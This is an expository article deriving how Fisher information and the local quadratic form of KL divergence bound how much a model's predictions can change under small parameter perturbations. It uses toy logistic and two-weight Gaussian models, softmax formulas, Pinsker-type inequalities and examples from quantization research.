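# Fisher information and the local curvature of KL divergence as bounds on how much a model's predictions can change

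## What do KL divergence and Fisher information measure?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Fisher information measures how strongly a statistical model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. For a small parameter change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix (the next section derives this). F is therefore useful for estimating how far a trained model's predictions can move before altering the model, for example by taking another training step or rounding its parameters to fewer digits. The largest eigenvalue of F limits that movement, but only for small enough changes and only on average over inputs.

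### A model as a family of distributions

A parametric model is a rule with a list of adjustable numbers, θ. For each input x and each value of θ, the rule assigns a probability p(y | x, θ) to every possible output y. These probabilities form the model's predictive distribution for x. The model is therefore a family of distributions, and θ picks out one member. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and θ can have billions of entries. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible output, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities p(y = c) = exp(f_c) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ).

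Nobody can work through billions of parameters by hand, so two toy models stand in for them.

Model A predicts yes or no. Its only parameter is a logit θ, and the probability of yes is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is what softmax gives for the two logits θ and 0. The model puts 50% on yes at θ = 0 and about 90% at θ = 2.2.

Model B predicts a number, the product a·b of its two parameters plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It is about the smallest "deep" network possible, with two layers of one weight each and an input fixed at 1. Adding noise is a standard way to make a network that outputs a number output a distribution instead. Amari adds the same unit noise to the output of a multilayer network in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, which makes minimising the squared error equivalent to maximising the probability of the data.

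### KL divergence and total variation

For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

When the output is continuous, as in model B, an integral replaces the sum. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback–Leibler information* gives this general form. Here P is always the old predictive distribution and Q the new one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same.

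The formula can be read as a measure of evidence. Suppose someone sees outputs from the old model and wonders whether they came from the old model or the new one. Each output favours one or the other by the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, and KL(P‖Q) is the average weight of evidence per output. At 0.01 nats per output, a hundred independent outputs supply one nat on average, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 and is still rather weak evidence. Kullback and Leibler (1951) had a similar idea in mind in *On information and sufficiency*, where they wrote that, for the statistician, two populations differ more or less according to how difficult it is to tell them apart with the best test.

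KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q. Moving model A from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.51 nats, and moving it from 0.9 back to 0.5 gives 0.37, because each direction averages over outputs from a different model. If the new model gives probability zero to an output that the old model sometimes produces, the divergence is infinite, even if the reverse divergence is modest. The asymmetry shrinks for small moves. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.52, both directions give 0.00080 nats. This happens because both directions have the same second derivative at the point where the distributions match (Grosse, 2013, *Fisher information*).

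Total variation (TV) reflects how often a model would behave differently more directly than KL divergence, which is measured in nats of evidence. *Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) gives two equivalent forms of TV. One is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|. The other is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, where an event is any set of outputs. For example, if three outputs have old probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and new ones 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the TV is 0.1. The event "the third output occurs" changes in probability by this amount. TV is symmetric, never exceeds 1, and limits the change in probability of every event at once. If the TV for some input is 0.02, the probability that the next token is a digit, a capitalised word, or in any other set of tokens has changed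 by at most 0.02.

### The score and the Fisher matrix

KL divergence and TV compare two given distributions, whereas Fisher information requires only one distribution and its parameter derivatives. Fisher information is defined using the score, the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to θ. The score has one entry per parameter, which gives the relative rate at which the probability of the output y changes as that parameter increases.

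In model A the score is 1 − p if the output is yes and −p if it is no. Its average, with outputs weighted by the model's own probabilities, is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. This holds generally. Probabilities sum to one whatever θ is, so whatever some outputs gain, others must lose. (The proof swaps a derivative with a sum or an integral, and *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) lists this as its one condition.) Since its average is always zero, the score is informative only through its spread, and the Fisher matrix F is that spread, the covariance of the score:

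F = E[ ∇ log p(y | x, θ) · ∇ log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ ].

For model A, the Fisher information is a single number, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). It is 0.25 at θ = 0, about 0.045 at θ = 3 and below 0.007 at θ = 5. Model A's predictions are therefore most sensitive to its logit when p = 0.5, and barely change with it when p is close to 0 or 1.

The expectation in that formula involves two choices, one of which is the set of inputs. Each input x has its own predictive distribution and its own covariance of scores, and F averages these covariances over some set of inputs. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) gives one version that averages over the true distribution of inputs and another that averages over the training inputs, which is the one people can compute for a real network. The KL divergence of a whole model is also an average over inputs. Martens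 shows that the probability of the inputs cancels out of the log ratio, because the model governs only y given x. A Fisher matrix is therefore always specific to a set of inputs. Moving the parameters in a direction that greatly changes predictions on source code may barely change predictions on French prose. The scale of the matrix also varies between papers. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) sums over the inputs where Martens averages, which multiplies every eigenvalue by the number of inputs.

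The other choice concerns outputs, and here the definition leaves no freedom: they come from the model. For each input, the average runs over all possible y, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns at the current θ. Correct answers play no part. F describes how the model's predictions respond to its parameters, whether or not those predictions are any good, and that is what makes it suitable for comparing a model with an altered copy of itself. (Putting the labels from the data in place of the model's outputs gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher.)

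### Why "information"?

The name "Fisher information" comes from the problem of estimating a parameter from data, and it is older than Shannon's information theory. Fisher (1922) called a statistic efficient if in large samples its distribution tends to a normal one with the least possible standard deviation, and he used the term "intrinsic accuracy" for the precision per observation that such a statistic achieves in locating an error curve. In the modern notation of Villani's *Fisher Information in Kinetic Theory* (2025), the maximum-likelihood estimate from N observations scatters around the true parameter with covariance F⁻¹/N. This covariance depends on sensitivity because data can separate two nearby parameter values only if those values predict noticeably different data. Rao proved in *Information and the Accuracy Attainable in the Estimation of Statistical Parameters* (1945) that no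 unbiased estimate of a single parameter can have a variance below 1/F. In the same paper, he treated each distribution in a family as a point in a "population space". He proposed measuring the divergence between two neighbouring points by the variance of the relative change in probability density between them, which is a quadratic form with Fisher's matrix in it. Kullback and Leibler started from Shannon's definition of information, which they generalised, and described Fisher's concept as "quite different" from theirs though not unrelated. Amari later applied Rao's geometry to neural networks with the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by F⁻¹ so that the length of a training step reflects the change in the network's distributions rather than in its raw parameters. His best-known account is *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998).

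### Eigenvalues as stretch

When a model has many parameters, F is a matrix. The score along a unit vector v is the rate at which an output's log probability changes as the parameters move in that direction, and vᵀFv is the variance of this score across outputs, so it cannot be negative. The eigenvectors of F are mutually perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the value of vᵀFv along it. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the maximum of vᵀFv over all directions. If an eigenvalue is zero, then to first order no prediction changes along its eigenvector. A parameter value where this happens is called a singular point.

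Grosse describes the effect as a change of coordinates. Multiplying parameter changes by the square root of F scales them by √λ along each eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, which stretches directions of large Fisher information and shrinks directions of small Fisher information. In the new coordinates, the KL divergence near the starting point is approximately half the squared ordinary distance. In Rao's example of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the matrix has diagonal entries 1/σ² for the mean and 2/σ² for the standard deviation, and zeros off the diagonal. Shifting the mean by 0.1 therefore produces a KL divergence a hundred times larger when σ = 1 than when σ = 10.

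The eigenvalues of the Fisher information depend on the choice of parameters. Model A could use the probability p as its parameter instead of the logit θ. The family of distributions would be the same, but the Fisher information would become 1/(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as the model becomes certain. In θ, it is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. Both values are correct because equal steps in p and θ change the distribution by different amounts. A step of 0.01 in p from 0.985 to 0.995 changes the odds greatly, while a step of 0.01 in θ always changes them only slightly. λ_max therefore describes changes of a given Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) in one particular set of parameters. The radius r, which limits that length, has no meaning until the parameters are fixed.

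Model B illustrates the eigenvalues of F when there is more than one parameter direction. Its score is (y − ab)·(b, a). The noise y − ab has variance 1, so F has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its eigenvalues are a² + b², in the direction (b, a), and 0, in the direction (a, −b).

For a model that predicts a Gaussian with mean ab and unit variance, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix at a = 2 and b = 1 is 5. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is exactly half the squared difference of their means. A step of length 0.1 in the direction (1, 2) moves the mean from 2 to about 2.228, a divergence of about 0.026 nats. A step of the same length in the direction (2, −1) moves the mean only to 1.996, a divergence of about 0.000008 nats, about 3,000 times smaller.

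The Fisher information matrix has a zero eigenvalue because the two parameters are redundant. Predictions depend only on the product ab, so (2, 1) and (4, ½) give the same predictor, although they are more than two units apart in parameter space. The same redundancy exists at every parameter value of model B, so the matrix is singular everywhere. At a = b = 0, every entry of the matrix is zero.

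## Why does KL divergence grow quadratically near a parameter value?

KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when the parameter change δ is zero, so it has a minimum at δ = 0. If it is smooth, its first derivative is zero there, so it has no linear term and its growth for small δ comes from the second derivative. Doubling a small parameter change therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. *Local divergence*, a chapter of Strimmer Lab's online statistics notes, gives this argument. A longer derivation through the score reaches the same result, identifies the second derivative as the Fisher matrix, and states the assumptions explicitly.

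### The expansion, term by term

Fix one input x and write K(δ) for the KL divergence from the old predictive distribution to the new one:

K(δ) = E[ log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x, θ + δ) ],

where the expectation runs over outputs y from the old model. Only the logarithm containing θ + δ depends on δ. Its Taylor expansion around θ is

log p(y | x, θ + δ) = log p(y | x, θ) + sᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_y δ + higher-order terms,

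where s is the score for the output y and H_y is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to the parameters. Putting this into K(δ) and averaging over y gives

K(δ) = −E[s]ᵀδ − ½ δᵀE[H_y]δ + higher-order terms.

The constant has gone because log p(y | x, θ) cancels against itself. The linear term is zero because the score has mean zero. To finish, −E[H_y] has to equal the covariance of the score. Differentiating log p(y) twice gives, for each output,

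H_y = ∇²p(y) / p(y) − s sᵀ.

Now average over y with weights p(y). In the fraction the weights cancel the denominator and leave Σ_y ∇²p(y), which is the second derivative of Σ_y p(y). That sum is 1 whatever θ is, so its second derivative is zero. Hence −E[H_y] = E[s sᵀ] = F, and

KL = ½ δᵀFδ + remainder.

Averaging both sides over a set of inputs gives the same formula for the whole model, with F averaged over the same set.

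The squared score s sᵀ and the curvature −H_y agree only on average, and only when the average is weighted by the model's own probabilities. Kunstner and colleagues note that this may seem counterintuitive. In model A at p = 0.9, the squared score is 0.01 for a yes and 0.81 for a no, while the curvature is 0.09 for both. The model's probabilities give an average squared score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which matches the curvature. If 30% of the answers in a dataset were no, the squared scores would average 0.25, nearly three times the curvature.

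### Conditions on the model

The derivation requires log p to be twice differentiable in the parameters, and it moves two derivatives outside a sum or integral over outputs. Every output that the old model can produce must also remain possible under the new one. If the second derivatives are continuous, the remainder shrinks faster than ‖δ‖². If log p has three bounded derivatives, the remainder is at most a constant times ‖δ‖³. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) uses this second form. Neither result gives an explicit limit on the size of the remainder, which a usable bound needs.

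A footnote in *Lecture-21*, notes from the Indian Institute of Science, describes a model with finite Fisher information F whose KL divergence does not grow quadratically. The model's density is positive only on an interval, and changing the parameter θ slides that interval along the line. For example, let the density be 30u²(1 − u)² for u = y − θ between 0 and 1. Then F is 40 at every θ, so the quadratic estimate for a shift of 0.01 is 0.002 nats. The true divergence is infinite for any positive shift, because the old model occasionally produces an output just above θ, to which the new model gives probability zero. To fix this, the notes compare the old distribution with an equal mixture of old and new. That divergence is finite and grows as F times the squared shift divided by 8, which is 0.0005 nats here.

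Softmax models don't have this problem because they have finitely many outputs, so the derivative and sum can be exchanged, and every output has positive probability as long as the logits are finite. The expansion also requires the logits to be smooth in the parameters. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged) have kinks at the parameter values where some unit's input is exactly zero. The expansion holds inside each smooth region, but a step that crosses a kink adds additional error.

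### Model A from θ = 0

At θ = 0, model A assigns 50% probability to yes and has Fisher information F = 0.25, so the quadratic estimate is δ²/8. The exact divergence is log((1 + e^δ)/2) − δ/2, which simplifies to log cosh(δ/2).

| δ | New probability of yes | Quadratic estimate (nats) | True KL, old to new | True KL, new to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.0313 | 0.0309 | 0.0303 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
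| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.434 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.603 |

The estimate is 1% too high at δ = 0.5, 15% too high at δ = 2 and about 50% too high at δ = 4. It overshoots because it uses the value of F at the start for the whole step, while the actual Fisher information p(1 − p) falls as p moves away from 0.5. For large δ the true divergence grows almost linearly, as δ/2 − log 2. (Other starting points can produce errors in the opposite direction, including large underestimates.)

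This starting point is also unusually kind to the estimate. At p = 0.5, raising the logit and lowering it by the same amount are mirror images, so the expansion has no cubic term:

log cosh(δ/2) = δ²/8 − δ⁴/192 + …

Halving a small δ therefore cuts the error about sixteenfold, where a cubic remainder would give a factor of eight.

We can test the quadratic estimate by doubling δ, even if we can't compute the remainder. If the estimate were exact, each doubling would multiply the divergence by 4. In the table, the factor is 3.88 from δ = 0.5 to 1, 3.61 from 1 to 2, and 3.05 from 2 to 4. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch* (2026) uses a scan of this kind on language models with rounded weights to detect when a perturbation has left the quadratic range.

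### The softmax form of F

For a model with many outputs, the Fisher matrix splits into one part that depends on the network and another that depends only on the probabilities. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose entry in row c and column i is the derivative of logit f_c with respect to parameter θ_i. Let p be the vector of output probabilities, and e_y the vector with 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule the score is

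s = Jᵀ(e_y − p).

Since J does not depend on which output occurs, the covariance of s is Jᵀ times the covariance of e_y times J. The covariance of e_y under the model's own probabilities is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over inputs gives

F = E_x[ Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J ],

the form in which Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, write it.

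The vector Δ = Jδ contains the first-order change in each logit. With it the quadratic form becomes

δᵀFδ = E_x[ Σ_c p_c Δ_c² − (Σ_c p_c Δ_c)² ] = E_x[ Var_p(Δ) ].

The quadratic estimate is therefore half the variance of the logit change across outputs, weighted by their old probabilities. For example, if the logit of one token with probability q increases by c, the estimated divergence is ½ q(1 − q)c².

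Because the estimate is a variance, it does not change when the same constant is added to every logit. This is correct, since softmax gives the same probabilities after such a shift. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, logit changes of (0, 0, 0.5) and (10, 10, 10.5) have the same effect on the predictions, and the estimate is 0.02 nats for both.

Real networks produce such shifts. Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026), in *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, ran the small language model DistilGPT-2 with some of its arithmetic cut to six significant bits, rounding up or down at random so that each error averaged zero. The final logits fluctuated by 6.23 (root mean square) when they did this in the projection at the end of the feed-forward layers, and by 4.27 when they did it in the layer that computes the logits. The average loss rose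 by only 0.05 nats with the feed-forward noise, but by 4.40 nats with the final-layer noise. The feed-forward noise was mostly a uniform shift, while the final layer's noise moved each token's logit differently.

*Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) reports that changing the output weights of a Phi language model before rounding increased the total logit error but reduced both the Fisher estimate and the actual KL divergence. The size of a logit error is thus a poor guide to how much the predictions have changed, even for judging which of two errors is worse.

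The estimate for a network treats the KL divergence as quadratic in the logits and the logits as linear in the parameters, and neither is exactly true. Model A has only the first error, because its parameter is itself a logit. Model B's KL divergence is exactly quadratic in the mean, so its error comes only from the curvature of its output. For the step of length 0.1 from (2, 1) in the direction (1, 2), the estimate is 0.0250 nats and the true divergence is 0.0259. The estimate is low because it leaves out the product of the two parameter changes, which also adds to the change in ab.

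### Where the two directions of KL separate

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, state an exact identity that is handy for going past second order. If Δ now stands for the actual logit change, including any curvature in the network, then

KL(old‖new) = log E_p[e^Δ] − E_p[Δ],

where E_p averages over outputs with the old probabilities. The logarithm expands into the cumulants of Δ. The mean cancels, and what remains is

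KL(old‖new) = ½ Var_p(Δ) + κ₃/6 + …,

with κ₃ = E_p[(Δ − E_p[Δ])³], which measures how lopsided the logit changes are. The reverse divergence is E_new[Δ] − log E_p[e^Δ]. Expanding the new model's average in the same way gives

KL(new‖old) = ½ Var_p(Δ) + κ₃/3 + …

The quadratic terms are identical, and the cubic terms differ by a factor of two.

In the three-token example, raising the logit of the 20% token by 0.5 gives a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04 and a κ₃ of 0.012. The quadratic estimate is 0.020 nats. Adding the cubic terms gives 0.022 for old to new and 0.024 for new to old, close to the true values of 0.0220 and 0.0239. Lowering the same logit by 0.5 leaves the quadratic estimate at 0.020 but reverses the sign of κ₃, and the true divergences become 0.0180 and 0.0161. A quadratic form gives the same value for δ and −δ, and the cubic term is the leading correction that can distinguish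 them. In model A at p = 0.5, the changes are symmetric, so κ₃ is zero and the two directions of KL divergence differ only from fourth order.

For any smooth model, with or without softmax, the reverse divergence exceeds the forward one by one sixth of E[(sᵀδ)³], up to fourth-order terms. The third moments of the score form the Amari–Chentsov tensor, also called the skewness tensor. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026), a particle-physics paper, obtains this tensor as the difference between third derivatives of the KL divergence in its two arguments. The gap can be wide for large changes. At δ = 4 in the table for model A, the divergence in one direction is more than twice the divergence in the other.

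The remainder can also be seen all at once. *SoftWater* (2026), a paper on rounding the output layer of classifiers, differentiates the forward divergence with respect to the logit change and finds the second derivative diag(q) − qqᵀ at every point, where q is the new distribution. It follows that the exact divergence is an integral of variances along the way:

KL(old‖new) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_{q_t}(Δ) dt,

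where q_t is the distribution after a fraction t of the logit change. If the variance stayed at its starting value, the integral would be exactly half of it. The softmax part of the remainder comes entirely from the variance changing between the old distribution and the new one.

### The Hessian of the training loss

Machine-learning papers often measure curvature with the Hessian of the training loss, and its largest eigenvalue goes by the name of sharpness. It is tempting to read it as a measure of how fast predictions change. For softmax models trained on the log probability of the correct label, the connection is close but imperfect. On one example with label y, the change in loss from a logit change Δ is exactly

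change in loss = (p − e_y)ᵀΔ + KL(old‖new),

as Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro derive. The linear part depends on the label and can have either sign, so a parameter change can lower the loss while moving the predictions a long way. The KL part does not involve the label.

The same split appears in the second derivatives with respect to the parameters:

∇²L = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_c (p_c − [c = y]) ∇²f_c,

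where [c = y] is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The part built from J is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It keeps the curvature of the loss and drops the curvature of the network, as *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) puts it, and it never has negative eigenvalues. Dangel and colleagues explain why it equals F on the same inputs. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ does not contain the label, so averaging over the model's outputs or plugging in the correct one gives the same result. Squared error with Gaussian noise has the same property. The terminology is a trap, however: Kim and colleagues call this matrix the "empirical FIM" when they compute it on training inputs, although it is not the empirical Fisher in the usual sense.

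The Hessian and F therefore differ by the sum containing ∇²f_c, the residual. It vanishes when the logits are linear in the parameters, as in model A or in the last layer of a network taken alone. It also becomes small when the model gives nearly all its probability to the correct labels, which Kim and colleagues call near interpolation. An uncertain model can also have a small average residual if the labels occur with the probabilities it predicts. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) notes that F approaches the Hessian as the model approaches the true distribution.

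Model B at a = 2 and b = 1 shows how the Hessian of the loss can differ from F when the label differs from the prediction. F has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), with eigenvalues 5 and 0, whatever the label. The Hessian of the loss ½(y − ab)² has rows (1, 4 − y) and (4 − y, 4). It equals F when y = 2, which is the model's prediction. Its eigenvalues are about 6.8 and −1.8 when y = 0, and about 4.3 and 0.7 when y = 5. The model's predictions and their sensitivity to the parameters are the same in all three cases. Sharpness can therefore be above or below the largest eigenvalue of F, so F is the matrix to use for limiting changes in predictions.

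*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) compared the two spectra in a trained network after rescaling both matrices as the Adam optimiser rescales gradients. At small and medium training batch sizes, the spectra agreed best among the largest eigenvalues. At large batch sizes, they agreed best among the many small ones, which is less helpful for estimating λ_max. The rescaled Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, almost entirely in one type of layer. These were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and significantly larger at 1,024. At 1,024, a search for the Hessian eigenvalue of greatest magnitude would return a direction of downward curvature in the loss, which F cannot have.

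## How does the largest eigenvalue turn this into a bound on predictions?

If we know the parameter change δ, we can evaluate ½ δᵀFδ directly. Often we know only the size of δ in advance, such as the length of a training step or the most that rounding can move each weight. The largest eigenvalue of F then determines the largest value of ½ δᵀFδ, in nats, over all changes of a given size. A further inequality converts this worst case into a bound on the change in probabilities.

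### The worst direction

The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of F are perpendicular unit vectors, so any δ is a sum Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ with squared length Σᵢ cᵢ². Written this way, the quadratic form has no cross terms:

δᵀFδ = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ² ≤ λ_max Σᵢ cᵢ² = λ_max ‖δ‖².

For every δ of length at most r, therefore,

½ δᵀFδ ≤ ½ λ_max r².

A change of length r along the top eigenvector, in either direction, reaches the bound of ½ λ_max r². This bound holds at any r for the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence, but only to leading order for the true divergence. As r shrinks, the ratio of the largest true divergence within distance r to ½ λ_max r² approaches 1, but at any particular r that divergence can be above or below the bound. The next section covers what a guarantee at finite r requires. In a large network, a random change of the same length usually affects the predictions far less than one along the top eigenvector.

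Kim and colleagues call the largest average KL divergence inside a Euclidean ball the "local inconsistency" of a model, and they approximate it by the same expression. Estimating it requires inputs but no labels.

### From nats to probabilities

A divergence of 0.005 nats means little to someone who wants to know whether a model will still give the same answers. Pinsker's inequality converts it to total variation:

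TV ≤ √(KL/2).

This is exact for any two distributions, however far apart, so it adds no new approximation. The proof is short. Let A be the set of outputs that are more probable under the old model than under the new one, and let p and q be its old and new probabilities, so that TV = p − q. Now suppose an observer learns only whether the output fell in A. A coarser observation cannot supply more evidence on average, so

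KL(old‖new) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Subtracting 2(p − q)² from the right-hand side gives a function that is zero at q = p and whose derivative with respect to q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Because q(1 − q) is at most ¼, this derivative is at most zero for q < p and at least zero for q > p. The function therefore has its minimum, zero, at q = p, so KL ≥ 2 TV².

Pinsker's version had the constant 1 where this one has 2. According to *Sharp Inequalities for f-divergences* (2013), Csiszár, Kemperman and Kullback proved the improved version independently at almost the same time. Gilardoni shows in *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszár's f-divergences. Part I* that no larger constant is possible, using a two-outcome distribution at p = ½ and a very small change. The definition of variational distance differs by a factor of two between papers. Gilardoni and many others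 omit the ½, so the distance runs from 0 to 2 and the same inequality reads KL ≥ ½V².

Pinsker's inequality is useless for large divergences. At 2 nats it gives TV ≤ 1, which is true of any two distributions. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists an alternative, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which always stays below 1 and is tighter than Pinsker's above about 1.6 nats. Below that it is looser, by a factor approaching √2 for small changes, so Pinsker's is the better choice with a local estimate.

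Putting ½ λ_max r² in place of KL gives

TV ≤ ½ r √λ_max, to leading order.

When F is averaged over a set of inputs, this bounds the average TV over the same set. The square root is concave, so taking the root after averaging never makes the bound smaller. Predictions on a single input can change much more than the average.

The bound is much tighter at some parameter values than at others. In model A at θ = 0, where F = 0.25, the bound for a step of 0.1 is 0.025, and the probability of yes rises by 0.02498. At θ = 3, where the model already puts 95% on yes, the bound for the same step is 0.0106, but the probability rises by only 0.0043.

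### The same constant from the score

It is also possible to bound the change in an event's probability without going through KL divergence at all, and this second derivation explains the slack at θ = 3. Let A be any event, and move the parameters along the line θ + tδ, with t running from 0 to 1. Since the derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, the rate of change at t = 0 is

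dP(A)/dt = Σ_{y∈A} p(y) sᵀδ = E[1_A · sᵀδ],

where 1_A is 1 if the output falls in A and 0 otherwise. The score has mean zero, so this expectation is the covariance of 1_A and sᵀδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of 1_A is √(P(A)(1 − P(A))), and that of sᵀδ is √(δᵀFδ), by the definition of F. Hence

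|dP(A)/dt| ≤ √(P(A)(1 − P(A))) · √(δᵀFδ) ≤ ½ r √λ_max.

Every step here is exact, but the result is a rate at the starting point. Using it as the total change assumes the rate stays constant over the whole step, which is correct only to leading order. Mielke (2025), in *Some notes on the Hellinger distance and various Fisher-Rao distances*, proves a more general form for smooth curves of distributions: the average of any bounded function changes no faster than the root mean square of the function times the root mean square of the relative growth rate of the probabilities. Along the line θ + tδ, that growth rate is sᵀδ.

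The constant ½ matches Pinsker's because √(P(A)(1 − P(A))) equals ½ exactly when the event A has probability ½, the case in which Pinsker's inequality is tightest. The bound is smaller for every other event. At θ = 3 in model A, the factor is 0.21 instead of the 0.5 in Pinsker's inequality, and the bound falls from 0.0106 to 0.0045, close to the true 0.0043. Similarly, in Gilardoni's argument the best constant improves when no event has probability ½.

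Even when the odds are equal, equality also requires sᵀδ to have the same magnitude for every output. Model A meets this condition at θ = 0, where the score is ½ for yes and −½ for no. A Gaussian's score varies in magnitude across outputs, so the TV from a small shift in its mean is only about 80% of the bound.

### Expected values of bounded quantities

Nothing in the covariance argument requires 1_A to be an indicator. For any quantity g(y) that depends on the output,

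|dE[g]/dt| ≤ sd(g) · √(δᵀFδ),

where sd(g) is the standard deviation of g under the old model. If g lies in an interval of width R, its standard deviation is at most R/2, so its expected value changes by at most about ½ R r √λ_max. An exact companion holds at any distance: |E_new[g] − E_old[g]| ≤ R · TV ≤ R √(KL/2).

Suppose g is the length of the next token in characters, which ranges from 1 to 20, and r √λ_max is 0.1. The average length then changes by at most about 0.95 characters. If the standard deviation of the length is 2.5 characters, the bound drops to 0.25 characters. Using the standard deviation is worthwhile whenever a quantity has a wide range but rarely takes values near the ends of it.

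Gilardoni also proves a lemma that combines the two advantages, holding at any distance and using the spread of g. With the constants from the proof of Pinsker's inequality in the same paper, the lemma becomes

|E_new[g] − E_old[g]| ≤ √(2 · Var_m(g) · KL(old‖new)),

where Var_m is the variance under a mixture of one third old model and two thirds new. It needs no limit on the range of g. Its drawback is that the variance depends partly on the new model, which may not exist yet.

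### Worked example: λ_max = 100 and r = 0.01

| Step | Value | Exact or leading order? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest quadratic estimate, ½ λ_max r² | 0.005 nats | Exact, for the estimate |
| Largest true KL divergence | About 0.005 nats | Leading order |
| Pinsker's inequality at a KL of 0.005 nats | TV ≤ 0.05 | Exact |
| Cauchy–Schwarz, ½ r √λ_max | Rate of change of any event's probability ≤ 0.05 | Exact at the starting point |
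| TV between old and new predictions | At most about 0.05 | Leading order |

An event with a probability of 50% could therefore end up between about 45% and 55%. KL grows with the square of r while TV grows in proportion to r, so a step one tenth the size gives 0.00005 nats and a TV of 0.005. Solving the formula for r gives the largest step allowed by a given tolerance. With the same eigenvalue, keeping TV below about 0.01 requires r to stay below 2 × 0.01/√100 = 0.002.

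The choice of inequality matters a lot for rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of 1% and the KL divergence is 0.005 nats. Pinsker's inequality allows the probability to rise to 6%. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound, with the factor √(0.01 × 0.99), limits it to about 2%, to leading order. The true maximum is 2.3%, which is higher because the event's variance grows with its probability. Gilardoni's lemma accounts for this growth and gives 2.4%. A limit of 0.05 on TV may offer almost no protection against rare failures, because the probability of such an event can more than double while the TV stays far below 0.05.

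### The radius depends on how the parameters are written

Model B predicts a mean of 1 at both (a, b) = (10, 0.1) and (1, 1), so its predictions at the two points are identical. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max = a² + b², is 100.01 at the first point, almost exactly the same as in the worked example, and 2 at the second. For r = 0.01, the bound on TV is therefore 0.050 at the first point and 0.007 at the second.

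Both numbers are right. The worst step of length 0.01 from (10, 0.1) is almost entirely an increase in b, which moves the mean from 1 to 1.1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.0050 nats and a TV of 0.040. From (1, 1), the worst step of the same length moves the mean only to 1.014, and the TV is 0.006. The first step has a larger effect because 0.01 is a larger fraction of a weight of 0.1 than of a weight of 1.

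*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives the general rule for a change of coordinates. If M is the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old, then a small change δ becomes Mδ, and F becomes M⁻ᵀFM⁻¹. The factors of M cancel in the quadratic form, so its value stays the same, but eigenvalues, determinants and Euclidean lengths generally change. In model B, the change (0.01, 0.01) at (1, 1) corresponds to (0.1, 0.001) at (10, 0.1), and the quadratic estimate is 0.0002 nats for both. Their lengths are 0.014 and 0.100, so a ball of radius 0.01 contains neither change, and a ball of radius 0.05 contains only the first.

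Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish a change of coordinates, which describes the same model with different parameters, from a symmetry, in which two points in the same parameter space make the same predictions. Going from the logit to the probability in model A is a change of coordinates, while going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in model B is a symmetry, and both change λ_max.

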